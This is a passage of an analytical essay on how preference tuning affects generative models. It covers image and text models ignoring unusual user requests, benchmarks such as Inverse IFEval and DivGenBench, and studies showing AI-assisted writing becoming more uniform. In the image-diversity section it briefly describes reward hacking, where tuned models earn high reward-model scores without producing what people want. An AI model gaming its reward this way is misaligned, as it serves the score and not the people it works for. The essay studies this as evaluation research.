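The company Krea AI thinks averaging people's tastes is a mistake. *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) relays the Krea team's example of two users, one who loves high fashion photography and one who likes minimalist drawings. A developer could easily tune a model to please either of them, but a model tuned to their merged judgements would lean too weakly in either direction to satisfy anyone. Krea instead tuned a model to its own team's taste. In the announcement Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the two companies present the result as an "opinionated" model that avoids the oversaturated "AI look".

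Flux Krea had the highest success rate in its family in Guo and colleagues' test, at 78%. The Krea team's argument doesn't really predict this. It explains why people might like a model tuned to their taste, but such a model could also be less responsive to requests for something else. Guo and colleagues suggest that Flux Krea did well because it started from the raw version of Flux Dev and was tuned relatively lightly, or because tuning it to a narrower taste preserved more of the original flexibility. Their test can't separate these explanations.

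Krea's newer model, Krea 2, allows a better comparison. Krea has published a Raw version with no post-training, which it recommends for further training, and a finished Turbo version for making pictures. Running the same unusual prompts through both would show how much all the training after Raw changes the images. It wouldn't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because Turbo was also distilled to make it faster.

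### Variety across many requests

Guo and colleagues measured whether a generator follows a single request, while Chen, Hu and colleagues measured how wide a range of pictures it produces over many requests in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They use "preference mode collapse" for a tuned model's tendency to settle on a narrow look that scores well. In one of their examples, the model responded to a prompt for minimalism with an oily, overworked picture, which the reward model still scored highly.

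Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, divided equally between faces, art styles, layouts and tones. For faces, they calculate the average cosine similarity between embeddings of the generated faces, so a lower number means more variety. For styles, they estimate how much of the range of a large art collection the pictures cover, relative to real paintings. For layouts, they locate the objects in different pictures made from the same prompt and subtract the average overlap from one. The tone score is

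PVS = std(saturation) + std(brightness) + std(contrast)

where std is the standard deviation across all the pictures. If a model makes everything bright and vivid, all three terms are small.

The team tuned Flux Dev with four methods, using HPSv2.1 as the reward. In a second set of runs, they added CLIP to the reward, which gives more weight to how well the picture matches the prompt.

| Model | Face similarity (lower is more varied) | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tone variety |
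|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| DanceGRPO with CLIP | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| Flow-GRPO with CLIP | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| SRPO | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Only the layout score measures output diversity in the ordinary sense, because it compares pictures made from the same prompt. The other scores use prompts that explicitly ask for different things, such as Rococo, Fauvism, a dimly lit scene or black and white. When Flow-GRPO cut the tone score by more than half, its pictures were too similar in tone to match their prompts, which is closer to overriding the requests than to repeating an output. The tone score doesn't check whether the dark pictures came from the prompts that asked for darkness,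 but 20 people also compared the five models trained or tested without CLIP. Asked which model best showed the requested variety in tone, they chose Flux Dev 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%.

Adding CLIP restored much of the lost variety on most measures, as expected from the balance between match and appeal. The two models that narrowed most had also become worse at following instructions in general. On GenEval, a test of simple requests about objects, DanceGRPO fell from 0.66 to 0.52, and Flow-GRPO did about the same. Some of DanceFlux's trouble with ugly pictures may therefore come from a general decline in following prompts rather than a specific bias against ugliness. Researchers call this kind of overtraining reward hacking, where a model gets high scores from its reward model without producing what people want.

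Preference tuning didn't always narrow the range. SRPO beat Flux Dev on three of the four measures, and D²-Align, Chen and colleagues' own method, beat it on all four. D²-Align first learns a correction for the reward model's biases, then tunes the generator on the corrected score. But both methods trained the generator for only 20 steps, compared with 300 for DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. The steps aren't equivalent across methods, but less training could explain part of the difference. SRPO ended with a slightly lower HPSv2.1 score than Flux Dev, so it hadn't moved far towards the images that reward model scores highly.

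### Flaws, defaults and personal taste

Guo and colleagues defend blur, noise and clashing colours only when a user deliberately asks for them, not when a model produces them by mistake. In response to the objection that a generator should avoid such faults, they point out that critics first rejected Fauvism and Expressionism for breaking the conventions of their day, and that Dada artists used ugliness to confront the horror of the First World War. The idea that whether an effect is a flaw depends on the picture's purpose seems right for a clear request, but it doesn't help when "badly lit" in a prompt might be a complaint about an earlier picture.

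Others argue that a product with millions of users should follow the majority's taste. Guo and colleagues accept this as a default when the user hasn't expressed a preference. They object when the model keeps to the default despite an explicit instruction, because the user then has to adapt to the model, which they call "reversed alignment". They also deny that there has to be a trade-off between serving majority taste and following unusual requests, since Nano Banana makes polished pictures by default and ugly ones on request. Its 99% success rate shows that a single model can do both, but not how Google achieved this or whether preference tuning helped or hindered, because there is no untuned version to compare.

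A default could also vary from person to person. *Personalized Image Generation with Reasoning and Reflection* (Ni, Tran and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which a generator has to infer someone's taste from their Amazon reviews or Instagram posts. Existing methods performed poorly, and the paper's own system improved personalisation scores by an average of 15%. Inferring what a person likes is different from following an unusual instruction, which the benchmark doesn't test. One of the quality measures is an aesthetic predictor that doesn't take the user into account, so a system that correctly learned that someone likes murky photographs could score lower for making one.

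## Requests for unconventional text, and how to test for override

Requests for text can go wrong in the same way as a request for a blurred photograph. A model may give bullet points to someone who asked for advice without a list, or correct a spelling mistake that someone wanted left in. Researchers have tested language models on many such requests and found frequent failures. But few of these tests can distinguish an override from an ordinary mistake, so they give only a rough idea of how often overrides happen.

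### Training conventions in reverse

*Inverse IFEval* (2025) is a test from ByteDance and three Chinese universities, named after IFEval, a standard test of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The team had helped to prepare example answers for supervised fine-tuning and noticed that annotators follow the same conventions. They give correct answers, comment their code and put advice in lists. The team reversed these conventions to create eight types of question. Experts wrote the first examples, language models generated more, and people reviewed the results. The test has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese.

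The table gives English scores from 2025, as percentages, for two OpenAI models at a high reasoning setting and for two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B.

| Type | Example | o3-high | GPT-5-high | Qwen3, with reasoning | Qwen3, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate errors | Three sentences about traffic lights, with one, two and three typos | 88.4 | 83.7 | 56.6 | 35.7 |
| Code without comments | A database command with no comments and no text around it | 82.9 | 83.7 | 79.7 | 85.4 |
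| Unconventional format | Ten pieces of fitness advice, with no list or separate paragraphs | 68.4 | 72.7 | 57.9 | 21.7 |
| Wrong answers on purpose | Ten easy questions, only five to be answered correctly | 78.9 | 75.3 | 58.4 | 21.9 |
| False source text | Naming the author of a Sherlock Holmes novel from a passage that credits H. G. Wells | 82.1 | 76.5 | 68.5 | 51.9 |
| Flawed question | A multiple-choice sum with no correct option | 56.7 | 60.0 | 5.9 | 34.8 |
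| Misleading puzzle | How far two runners go on a 400-metre path, with their speeds given | 70.6 | 64.9 | 40.3 | 46.8 |
| Changed instructions | Several questions withdrawn one after another, leaving one about triangles | 84.6 | 78.4 | 64.8 | 59.3 |
| All questions | | 75.7 | 73.7 | 54.2 | 40.3 |

Only the top five rows involve a request for something unconventional. The flawed questions test almost the opposite, because they reward a model for refusing to follow the apparent instruction. In one, the model must choose the total number of televisions that two workshops assemble in 20 days if they make 36 and 40 a day. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519, so a model that picks any of them fails. The runners' puzzle tests whether a model disregards the speeds, which don't affect the answer.

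On the five types that ask for something unconventional, the Qwen model with reasoning averages 64% and the one without averages 43%. On the other three types, the model with reasoning does worse, averaging 37% compared with 47%. The overall gap of 14 points therefore understates how much better the reasoning model was at following unusual instructions. The two models are separate releases, so their training may also differ in other ways.

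Reasoning may therefore help a model do something odd on request, even though Parikh found that reasoning makes most models more conventional when the prompt leaves the choice open.

### Where the failures come from

The 2025 version of *Inverse IFEval* attributed models' poor scores to habits learned in supervised fine-tuning. The conference version (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) attributes them to "alignment training" more generally. Neither version tests a base model or compares stages of training, so the results can't support either explanation. The paper treats the poor scores of Qwen's instruction-tuned models as a sign that fine-tuning causes the problem, but o3 and GPT-5, which scored highest, are tuned models too.

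The conventions could also come from pretraining, since most published advice is spelled correctly and most published answers are meant to be right. *Absurd World* (2026), which tests models on small tasks whose rules contradict what they have learned to expect, cites research that traces such expectations to pretraining. It also summarizes earlier work as showing that RLHF improves compliance in general, but that the improvement does not hold when an instruction contradicts a dominant training pattern. On that account, preference tuning fails to remove conventions the model had already learned.

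The published errors are of different kinds. ByteDance's Doubao model was told to answer five easy questions and get only one right, but it answered all five correctly, clearly substituting a conventional response for the requested one. Claude 4 Opus wrote ordinary paragraphs when asked to plan a trip without a list or separate sections. But when asked to put one, two and three typos into successive sentences, it put four in the last one, so it followed the instruction to make mistakes but got the number wrong. The benchmark gives all three answers the same mark.

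Some failures depend on how the grader reads the request. One prompt asked for descriptions of at least 23 high-protein foods and told the model to avoid "bullet point format". OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B used a numbered list, and the team marked it wrong. The user probably didn't want any kind of list, but the model did avoid bullet points.

When Zhang, Lei and colleagues also took the best of 32 answers to each question, four of five models scored close to 90% or higher. They conclude that the tasks are within the models' abilities. This is weaker evidence of competence than it sounds, because a model that succeeds on only 7% of independent attempts has a 90% chance of at least one success in 32. It does show that these models can produce most of the requested answers, so sheer inability is unlikely to explain most failures.

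The team doesn't claim that the requests are useful in themselves. It compares them to the puzzles in an IQ test, which people rarely see in daily life but may still measure a general ability. This is reasonable for ranking models, but less helpful for estimating how often real users encounter an override. Few people need exactly five wrong answers, and the test doesn't include requests like a novelist's for an unlikeable narrator.

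### Later scores

ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports Inverse IFEval scores for models from late 2025 onwards. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 80.9 and Gemini 3 Pro 79.6, ahead of ByteDance's Seed2.0 Pro at 78.9. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 72.4 and GPT-5.2, at its high setting, 72.3. Google's models had improved on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 70.6 in English and 74.5 in Chinese, but OpenAI's had not improved on GPT-5-high, which scored 73.7 and 76.0. ByteDance made both the test and Seed2.0 Pro, and small differences between its earlier and later results may reflect changes in how it ran the test.

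For newer models, the best evidence comes from tests that identify each model's defaults and then ask for something else. If a model already writes in paragraphs, obeying "don't use bullet points" doesn't show that it can override a default. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem. The researchers gave 12 models 60 multi-turn coding tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules about matters such as code style and output. To find the defaults, they reran tasks with a rule withheld, and used their own judgement where that gave no clear evidence.

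Every model did worse on rules that opposed the usual default. Claude Opus 4.7 followed 85.9% of all rules but 78.6% of the opposing ones. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 83.1% and 77.0%. The difference averaged 5.8 points across the 12 models, but this understates the gap because the overall figure includes the opposing rules, which make up just over half of the verdicts. Between the opposing rules and the remaining rules, the average difference is about 12 points.

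Even this larger gap doesn't measure how often a model's default overrides a request. Some outputs satisfy a rule only because it happens to match the default, and rules that oppose the default may be harder to follow for unrelated reasons. A model can also break a rule without returning to its default.

In *ReFormBench*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) identified defaults more precisely, for each model and question. They first asked models 910 questions without formatting instructions and recorded features such as headings, lists and closing offers of help. They then asked the same questions with three formatting instructions at a time. An instruction such as "no lists" opposed a model's default only if the model had used a list in its first answer to that question. Otherwise, the model could comply without changing anything.

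Gao and colleagues tested ten models on instructions that went against each model's default. Each instruction recurred across versions of a question, and a model succeeded only if it followed the instruction in every version that contained it. Kimi K3 did best at 80.2%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 78.6%, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63.7%. When a model had to follow three such instructions wherever they appeared, even Kimi K3 scored only 50.0%. These scores are low partly because the team removed the easiest combinations from the test.

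A smaller experiment with Qwen3.6-27B is more informative about the effect of the default. When given one formatting instruction at a time, the model failed to follow 8.7% of those that matched its default and 13.2% of those that opposed it. If the two groups were otherwise equally hard, about two thirds of the failures on opposing instructions would have happened even if the instructions had matched the default, so attributing the full 13.2% to the default would overstate its effect.

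Gao and colleagues took a single unprompted answer as the default for each question. A second answer might have used a different format, so they may have assigned some instructions to the wrong group. They also tested only formatting in single answers, where a program or a careful reader can usually tell whether the model followed the instruction. Taste in fiction is harder to score, and a model that has learned to omit headings may still give every story a hopeful ending.

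### Em dashes and fading instructions

The em dash is a familiar example. ChatGPT used it so often that many readers came to see it as a sign of machine writing, although plenty of people use it too. ChatGPT often kept using it after users asked it to stop. According to heise online's *Sam Altman*, OpenAI knew about the problem but hadn't been able to solve it.

In mid-November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do" when users ban em dashes in their custom instructions, the standing preferences it applies to every conversation. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* reports that Altman called this a "small-but-happy win" and that OpenAI confirmed the change. The default stayed the same, so people who set no such instruction could still expect em dashes.

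Before the fix, this was a plain override. It also fits awkwardly with the theory that models produce what most people like, since many users found the dashes annoying or embarrassing. Raters might have preferred text containing them without noticing the punctuation, or the habit might come from the training text. Neither the announcement nor the news coverage identifies the cause. They also give no failure rate, so readers cannot tell how much worse ChatGPT was at avoiding em dashes than at following other punctuation rules.

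Where an instruction appears can also matter. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues gave coding agents conflicting rules in different places. The agents tended to follow rules in system prompts, project files and user messages over rules in the descriptions of tools and skills. A comparison of two instructions is therefore fair only if both appear in the same place.

Models can also follow an instruction at first and later stop. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites two benchmarks in which models followed instructions less well as the context grew longer and the instructions more complex. It also discusses a curve from a blog, meant only as an illustration, in which compliance collapses between the fifth and twentieth turns. If a model avoids em dashes for ten messages and then starts using them again, it may have lost track of the instruction,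 or it may have returned to its default despite the instruction. Testing an ordinary instruction given at the same point in the conversation would help distinguish these explanations. If the model stops following "use British spelling" just as quickly, it has a general problem with long conversations.

Agents built on recent models still have trouble with instructions about content and formatting. *MultiVerse* (2026), which tested models including GPT-6 Astra, found that models most often broke these instructions, along with those about procedure and when to ask for clarification. *MultiVerse* added instructions to each task until a reference model failed, so its failure rates show which kinds of instruction are hard to follow in deliberately difficult tasks, but are weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use.

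### The ordinary twin

A fair test of override starts by pairing each unusual request with an ordinary one that has the same subject, length and number of instructions but a more popular aim. For example, a tester might ask for a 300-word story about two neighbours whose quarrel is never resolved, and for another of the same length in which the same neighbours make peace. If the model can't write a coherent story of that length, it will fail both requests, and the pair will add nothing to the estimate of override.

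Comparing scores on IFEval and Inverse IFEval doesn't isolate override, because the questions differ in subject, length and difficulty as well as in how conventional they are. Qwen3-235B without reasoning ranked fifth on IFEval and near the bottom on Inverse IFEval, which suggests a specific weakness, but the other differences could also explain the gap.

The ordinary twin has a weakness too, because the model might have ended the story with a reconciliation without being asked. The tester should also run a version with no instruction about the ending. If 90% of those stories end in reconciliation, success on the ordinary twin mostly reflects the model's default, and following the unusual request means departing from a strong default, whereas if only half do, the default is weak. Repeating this version several times would avoid ReFormBench's reliance on a single answer.

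Each request should also be tested in several wordings. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found that models often passed an ordinary instruction but failed close variants of it. The best model's score fell from 92.1% on the original IFEval prompts to 71.0% when it had to be reliable across the variants, and the weakest model's fell from 58.0% to 22.2%. A model that fails one unusual prompt may therefore have failed because of the phrasing. Negative wording needs particular care. For example, "the quarrel is still going on in the last line" is a useful alternative to "the quarrel is never resolved".

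### Ability and types of failure

A model that succeeds on the ordinary version of the request can write a story, but it may not be able to write one without a resolution. A separate check should ask for the same unusual feature in a setting where it is normal. For example, the opening chapter of a novel usually leaves its conflicts open, so a model that can write one with an unresolved quarrel has the necessary skill. Similarly, a model that is supposed to give wrong answers on purpose can be asked to write the wrong options for a multiple-choice quiz. If it writes good wrong options but answers correctly when asked for a wrong answer, lack of ability doesn't explain the failure.

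Many scoring systems blur this distinction. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that responds to a question by saying it is still learning about it. The grader can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or failed to follow the instruction. IFEval has the opposite problem. It checks only the stated requirements and ignores the content, so a response of any single letter could pass one of its story prompts.

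Testers then need to sort the failures. A conventional substitute is a competent response that ignores the unusual instruction, such as a well-written story in which the neighbours shake hands. A garbled attempt moves towards the request but goes wrong, perhaps with a quarrel that changes subject halfway through or a story that stops after 40 words. Refusals and partial overrides each need their own category. An example of a partial override is a story in which the neighbours don't make peace but exchange a hopeful smile in the last line.

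A failed response is evidence of override only when the model substitutes more conventional text for what was requested. Garbled attempts point to a lack of skill or attention, and more practice with similar tasks might fix them without changing how the model weighs popular taste. Sorting failures into these two kinds takes more work than marking answers right or wrong, but the Inverse IFEval errors include both kinds, sometimes from the same model.

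### Who judges the answers

A judge biased toward conventional writing could mark a response as successful even when it substitutes conventional text for the unconventional text requested, much as HPSv3 favoured ordinary pictures in the image experiment. Reward models for text are also less reliable where raters disagree.

One safeguard is to ask narrow questions. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a test of judge models, breaks an instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no items and scores an answer by the share it satisfies. For the neighbours' story, the judge could check whether either character apologises or whether they agree on anything by the end, without deciding whether the story is good. A second judge could read the story without seeing the request and describe how it ends.

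The tester also has to check the judge for bias toward one verdict. People can write some stories that meet the unusual request and some polished ones that ignore it, and the judge should be equally accurate on both. A judge can be biased even when its overall accuracy is high. Inverse IFEval used a different judge model for each type of question and raised accuracy against human experts from 88% to 98%. But if 10 of 100 answers are conventional substitutes, a judge that is right 98 times could still miss two of the ten, and the measured rate of override would be 8% instead of 10%.

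Using more than one judge helps only if they make different mistakes. Gao and colleagues' two judges, from OpenAI and Google, agreed on 87.7% of 150,000 decisions. The team reviewed a sample of the disagreements by hand but didn't independently check the agreements, so it would have missed any wrong answers that both judges chose because of a shared preference.

The person who made the request should help judge the result, because a hired judge, like InstructGPT's labelers, has to guess what someone else's prompt meant. "Make it rough" could mean short sentences, bad grammar or an unpleasant narrator. The requester should say both whether the text does what they asked and whether they would keep it. Someone who asks for a bleak story and receives a hopeful one might like it better, but the model has still overridden the request.

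### A worked example

Suppose a tester runs 100 pairs of requests through a base model and a tuned version of it. The tester puts the same few worked examples before every prompt for both models, to help the base model treat each prompt as a request. The numbers below are invented.

| Result | Tuned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary twins done correctly | 95 | 70 |
| Unusual partners of those twins: done correctly | 63 | 40 |
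| Unusual partners of those twins: conventional substitute | 28 | 6 |
| Unusual partners of those twins: garbled attempt | 4 | 24 |
| Rate of override | 28/95 = 29% | 6/70 = 9% |
| Failures on all 100 unusual requests | 37 | 55 |

The last row counts all failures, and by that measure the tuned model is better at unusual requests. It does 63 of the 100 correctly, while the base model does 45 (the 40 in the table and five whose ordinary twins it had failed). Someone who wants an odd story should probably use the tuned model. But the two models fail for different reasons, which the count doesn't show. The base model's failures are mostly botched attempts. The tuned model can nearly always do the ordinary version, and when it fails at the unusual one, it usually writes something conventional instead. Tuning has made the model more capable and also raised its rate of override from 9% to 29%.

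The base model may override less often only because it garbles so many stories, which leaves it fewer chances to produce a competent substitute. The tester can check this by leaving out the garbled attempts. Of the remaining answers, the tuned model overrides 28 of 91 (31%) and the base model 6 of 46 (13%), which is only a slightly narrower gap than before.

The two rates also come from different sets of pairs, because the tuned model passed 25 more of the ordinary twins. The extra pairs might involve harder requests, where substitution is more likely. The two sets share at least 65 pairs, and the tester should repeat the comparison on the shared pairs alone. Huang and colleagues made a similar check by keeping only the 73% of cases in which every model clearly passed or failed, and the gap on rules that opposed defaults remained for all 12 models.

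With samples of this size, observed rates of 29% and 9% are consistent with a true difference of anywhere from about 10 to 32 percentage points. That is enough to show that post-training as a whole raised the rate in this invented case. To measure preference tuning's contribution, the tester would have to run the same pairs on the model saved after supervised fine-tuning. If that model already returned 25 substitutes, preference tuning would account for very little of the increase.

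## What happens when people write with AI help

People who write with a model usually reject some of its suggestions, rewrite others and add sentences of their own. This could restore the variety that the model's answers lack, but experiments have found that some of the sameness remains. Most of these experiments compare people using a tuned model with people using none, so they provide little evidence about the role of tuning, though one also gave some writers a base model.

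### Essays with a base model and a tuned one

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 American writers through the freelance site Upwork to write short opinion essays on questions such as whether college athletes should be paid. In each session, a writer wrote three essays on different topics: one alone, one with OpenAI's base model davinci, and one with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. Pressing the tab key brought up five possible continuations, which the writer could accept, edit or ignore. Writers had to ask for suggestions at least five times per assisted essay. This produced 300 essays, ten on each of ten topics in each condition.

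The writers relied on the two models to a similar extent. They asked for suggestions about nine times per essay and accepted about 70% of the time. The base model supplied 36% of the characters in the finished essays and the tuned model 32%, so heavier use of the tuned model can't explain the results.

To compare ideas as well as wording, Padmakumar and He had GPT-3.5 summarise each essay as a list of key points, about seven on average. They measured how much the lists for the same topic overlapped, then grouped similar points and counted the groups. A stricter version of the grouping merged only points with very similar wording.

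| Measure | Alone | With base model | With tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between essays' key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct key points, strict grouping | 98.2% | 97.1% | 95.0% |
| Distinct key points, loose grouping | 54.3% | 51.4% | 49.4% |
| Distinct five-word phrases | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Essays written with the tuned model had key points that were more similar, by a statistically significant margin, than those in either of the other groups. The difference between the base model and no model was not statistically significant. But the base model's figures fall between those of the other two groups in every row, and on the loose grouping, more than half of the total drop occurs between no model and the base model. With 100 essays per group, the base model may have had a small effect that the experiment couldn't detect.

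The differences are also small in absolute terms, and some of the repeated phrases just echo the question. A five-word phrase from the question about animal welfare appeared 12 times in the essays written with the tuned model, while no five-word phrase appeared more than seven times in the essays people wrote alone.

Most of the narrowing came from text the tuned model supplied. Its five suggestions at any one moment overlapped nearly twice as much as the base model's (0.20 against 0.11 on the same measure). The phrases people typed themselves were about equally varied in all three conditions, and their own key points were no more alike with the tuned model than with the base model. Padmakumar and He find this fairly reassuring because it suggests the model wasn't changing how people wrote the rest of the essay, but they caution that repeated use over a longer time might change it.

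This experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of tuning, since everyone within each assisted group used the same model and only the writing from the tuned-model group narrowed significantly. But the two models differed in other ways. OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on text-davinci-002, the model in janus's 2022 post, and davinci was probably not the base model for either. The post-training of text-davinci-003 also included more than one stage. The result therefore supports the claim that a tuned model narrows people's writing more than an untuned one, but it doesn't show that preference tuning is the reason. Both models are also very old now, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a current model and its own base model.

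### Better stories that are more alike

Less varied writing might be acceptable if each piece is better. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group worked alone. A second group could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Nobody could change the prompt or copy and paste the ideas. Another 600 people then rated the stories on nine-point scales, without knowing at first which writers had been offered help.

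| Change compared with writing alone | One idea available | Up to five ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness rating | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0 to 100) | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

"Usefulness" here means that a story suits its audience and could become a publishable book. The gains are modest, since 8.1% is about 0.3 points on the nine-point scale. They went mostly to people who had scored low on a word-association test of creativity before writing, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing. When the low scorers could get up to five ideas, their stories were rated as much as 26.6% better written, level with those of the most creative writers.

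The increase in similarity is harder to judge. It is less than one point out of 100, but embeddings of short adventure stories all score close together. Scores for people who wrote alone spanned only 8.1 points, so Doshi and Hauser describe the increase as 9% to 11% of that range. This comparison is rough because a range depends entirely on the two most extreme stories. Stories written with GPT-4's help were also about four points closer to the ideas it gave than unassisted stories were to ideas on the same topic that their writers had never seen. This suggests that writers anchored on what GPT-4 gave them.

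Novelty ratings rose even as the stories became more alike. This could happen because each evaluator read only six stories, two on each topic, and judged them one at a time. A plot can seem fresh to someone who hasn't read the other 90 versions of it. Raters in preference tuning also don't see how much a model's outputs resemble each other.

Doshi and Hauser call the result a social dilemma. Each writer does better by accepting help, but if everyone accepts it, readers get a narrower range of stories. How much this matters outside the experiment depends on the setting, because all the writers on a topic received answers to the same prompt, whereas a novelist would normally describe their own characters and plot. Ideas from a single human author might also have made the stories more alike, but the experiment had no group that received them.

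### Autocomplete for Indian and American writers

If a model's defaults suit some writers better than others, its suggestions can make the others write more like the group it suits. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, and gave about half of each group autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. Each person wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The suggestions appeared after a brief pause in typing, were at most ten words long, and could be accepted with the tab key.

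GPT-4o's first suggestion for a food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. Its first suggestion for a public figure never matched the person an Indian writer eventually chose. Indian writers still relied on the suggestions more than Americans did. On average, 53% of the characters in their texts came from GPT-4o, compared with 42% for Americans. Indian writers also edited the suggestions in slightly more of the tasks.

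With the suggestions, texts became more alike within each country and between the two. The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Agarwal and colleagues compared each country's assisted texts with the other's unassisted texts to see which group's style had shifted more. The Indian writers moved further towards the Americans' usual style than the Americans did towards theirs, though both shifts were small.

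They also trained a simple classifier to guess a writer's country. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% on unassisted texts to 83.5% on assisted ones, and on the leave emails it fell from 82.9% to 60%. The emails contain few obvious clues such as the name of a dish, so the larger fall suggests that AI help changed how people wrote as well as what they wrote about. But the classifier had only about 60 emails to learn from in each condition. The similarity results are also less certain than their tiny p-values imply, because the tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent when only 118 people wrote them.

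The evidence that people changed their choices is weaker. Three Indian writers with suggestions picked sushi as their favourite food, and none did without them. For festivals, 3 of 24 Indian writers chose Christmas without help and 5 of 36 chose it with help, almost the same rate. The descriptions changed more visibly. In one unassisted text about Diwali, the writer worshipped the goddess Laxmi with their family and lit earthen lamps. An assisted text mentioned lamps and fireworks, but the rest was about family gatherings, new clothes and happiness, which would fit many other holidays.

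With suggestions, Indian writers used a wider range of words within each text, matching the level of American writers. Individual diversity, the variety within one person's work, therefore rose by this measure, while collective diversity, the variety across everyone's work, fell.

In most of these cases, GPT-4o had no clear request to override. It suggested Christmas before the writer had named a festival, and in the team's preliminary checks it switched to Indian suggestions once the text gave it an Indian context. But a writer who accepts the default with one keystroke never adds the context that would have changed it. The Western default may come from the training text rather than from tuning, and the experiment had no base model for comparison.

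### The average effect

Many other experiments have tested whether AI help makes people's work more alike. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) is a meta-analysis that statistically pooled 61 effect sizes from 19 of them. It found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity, which publication bias did not explain. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of d = 0.334.

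The measure d is the difference between two group averages, divided by the standard deviation. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a d of 0.334 means that a randomly chosen piece made with AI has about a 59% chance of being more typical of its group than one made without it, compared with 50% if the two groups had the same average. Agarwal and colleagues found increases close to the 0.334 average, at 0.26 for Indians, 0.33 for Americans and 0.44 between the two countries.

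An effect of this size is not surprising when people write much of the text themselves. Suppose two essays each take 40% of their key points from the same model, which is about the median in Padmakumar and He's experiment. If you pick one point at random from each essay, both come from the model only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so even a very repetitive model can have only a limited effect on overall similarity. If the model's share rises to 80%, both points come from it 64% of the time. Small effects in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to the effect when a model does most of the writing.

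The effect also depends on the task. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that it was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker for very open tasks, such as listing unusual uses for a paperclip. De Rooij and Biskjaer found no strong evidence that the effect differed among these open tasks, writing and visual art.

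They also looked at a few studies that gave people a new task after they had stopped using AI, and found signs that their work was still more alike. This bears more directly than the main result on whether people "think alike," as their title puts it. People who paste in similar sentences from a model will produce similar texts whether or not their thinking has changed, and Padmakumar and He traced most of the effect to that kind of text. However, Dolan reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer regard the evidence for a lasting effect from these few studies as preliminary.

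All 19 studies compared people using AI with people working alone. Pooling their results makes it more certain that the effect exists, but can't show whether preference tuning contributes to it.

### Polishing a text

A writer can also finish a draft alone and then ask a model to improve it. Because the ideas are already in place, any loss of variety should mostly be in style. Zhivar Sourati and colleagues studied this in a paper published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026, using more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories, news articles, academic papers and political speeches. The paper combines an experiment with an analysis of trends over time, and the two support different conclusions.

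In the experiment, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote thousands of texts written by people. Rewriting reduced the variance of writing complexity by 21% to 50%, according to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). This range applies only to the rewritten texts, not to all 880,000 texts. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the typical distance from the average shrank by 11% to 29%. In 87% of cases, the original and the rewritten text scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning.

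The experiment compares each text with its own rewrite, so it gives good evidence that the rewriting caused the change. It measures what happens when a model rewrites everything and nobody rejects the result, so writers who accept only some edits would probably lose less variety. Complexity is also a narrow measure of variety. If a model simplifies one person's hard-to-follow sentences and expands another's very plain ones, the variance in complexity falls, even though both writers may prefer the result.

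Rewriting also removed clues about the author. Programs that infer personal traits from text were on average six percentage points less accurate on the rewritten versions. The links between pronoun use and extraversion, and between words about the future and age, weakened. Other links remained, such as the one between negative emotion and neuroticism. Nature Asia presents this as a problem for psychology, mental healthcare and recruitment, which use such clues. Job applicants who don't want employers to estimate their personality from a cover letter might welcome it.

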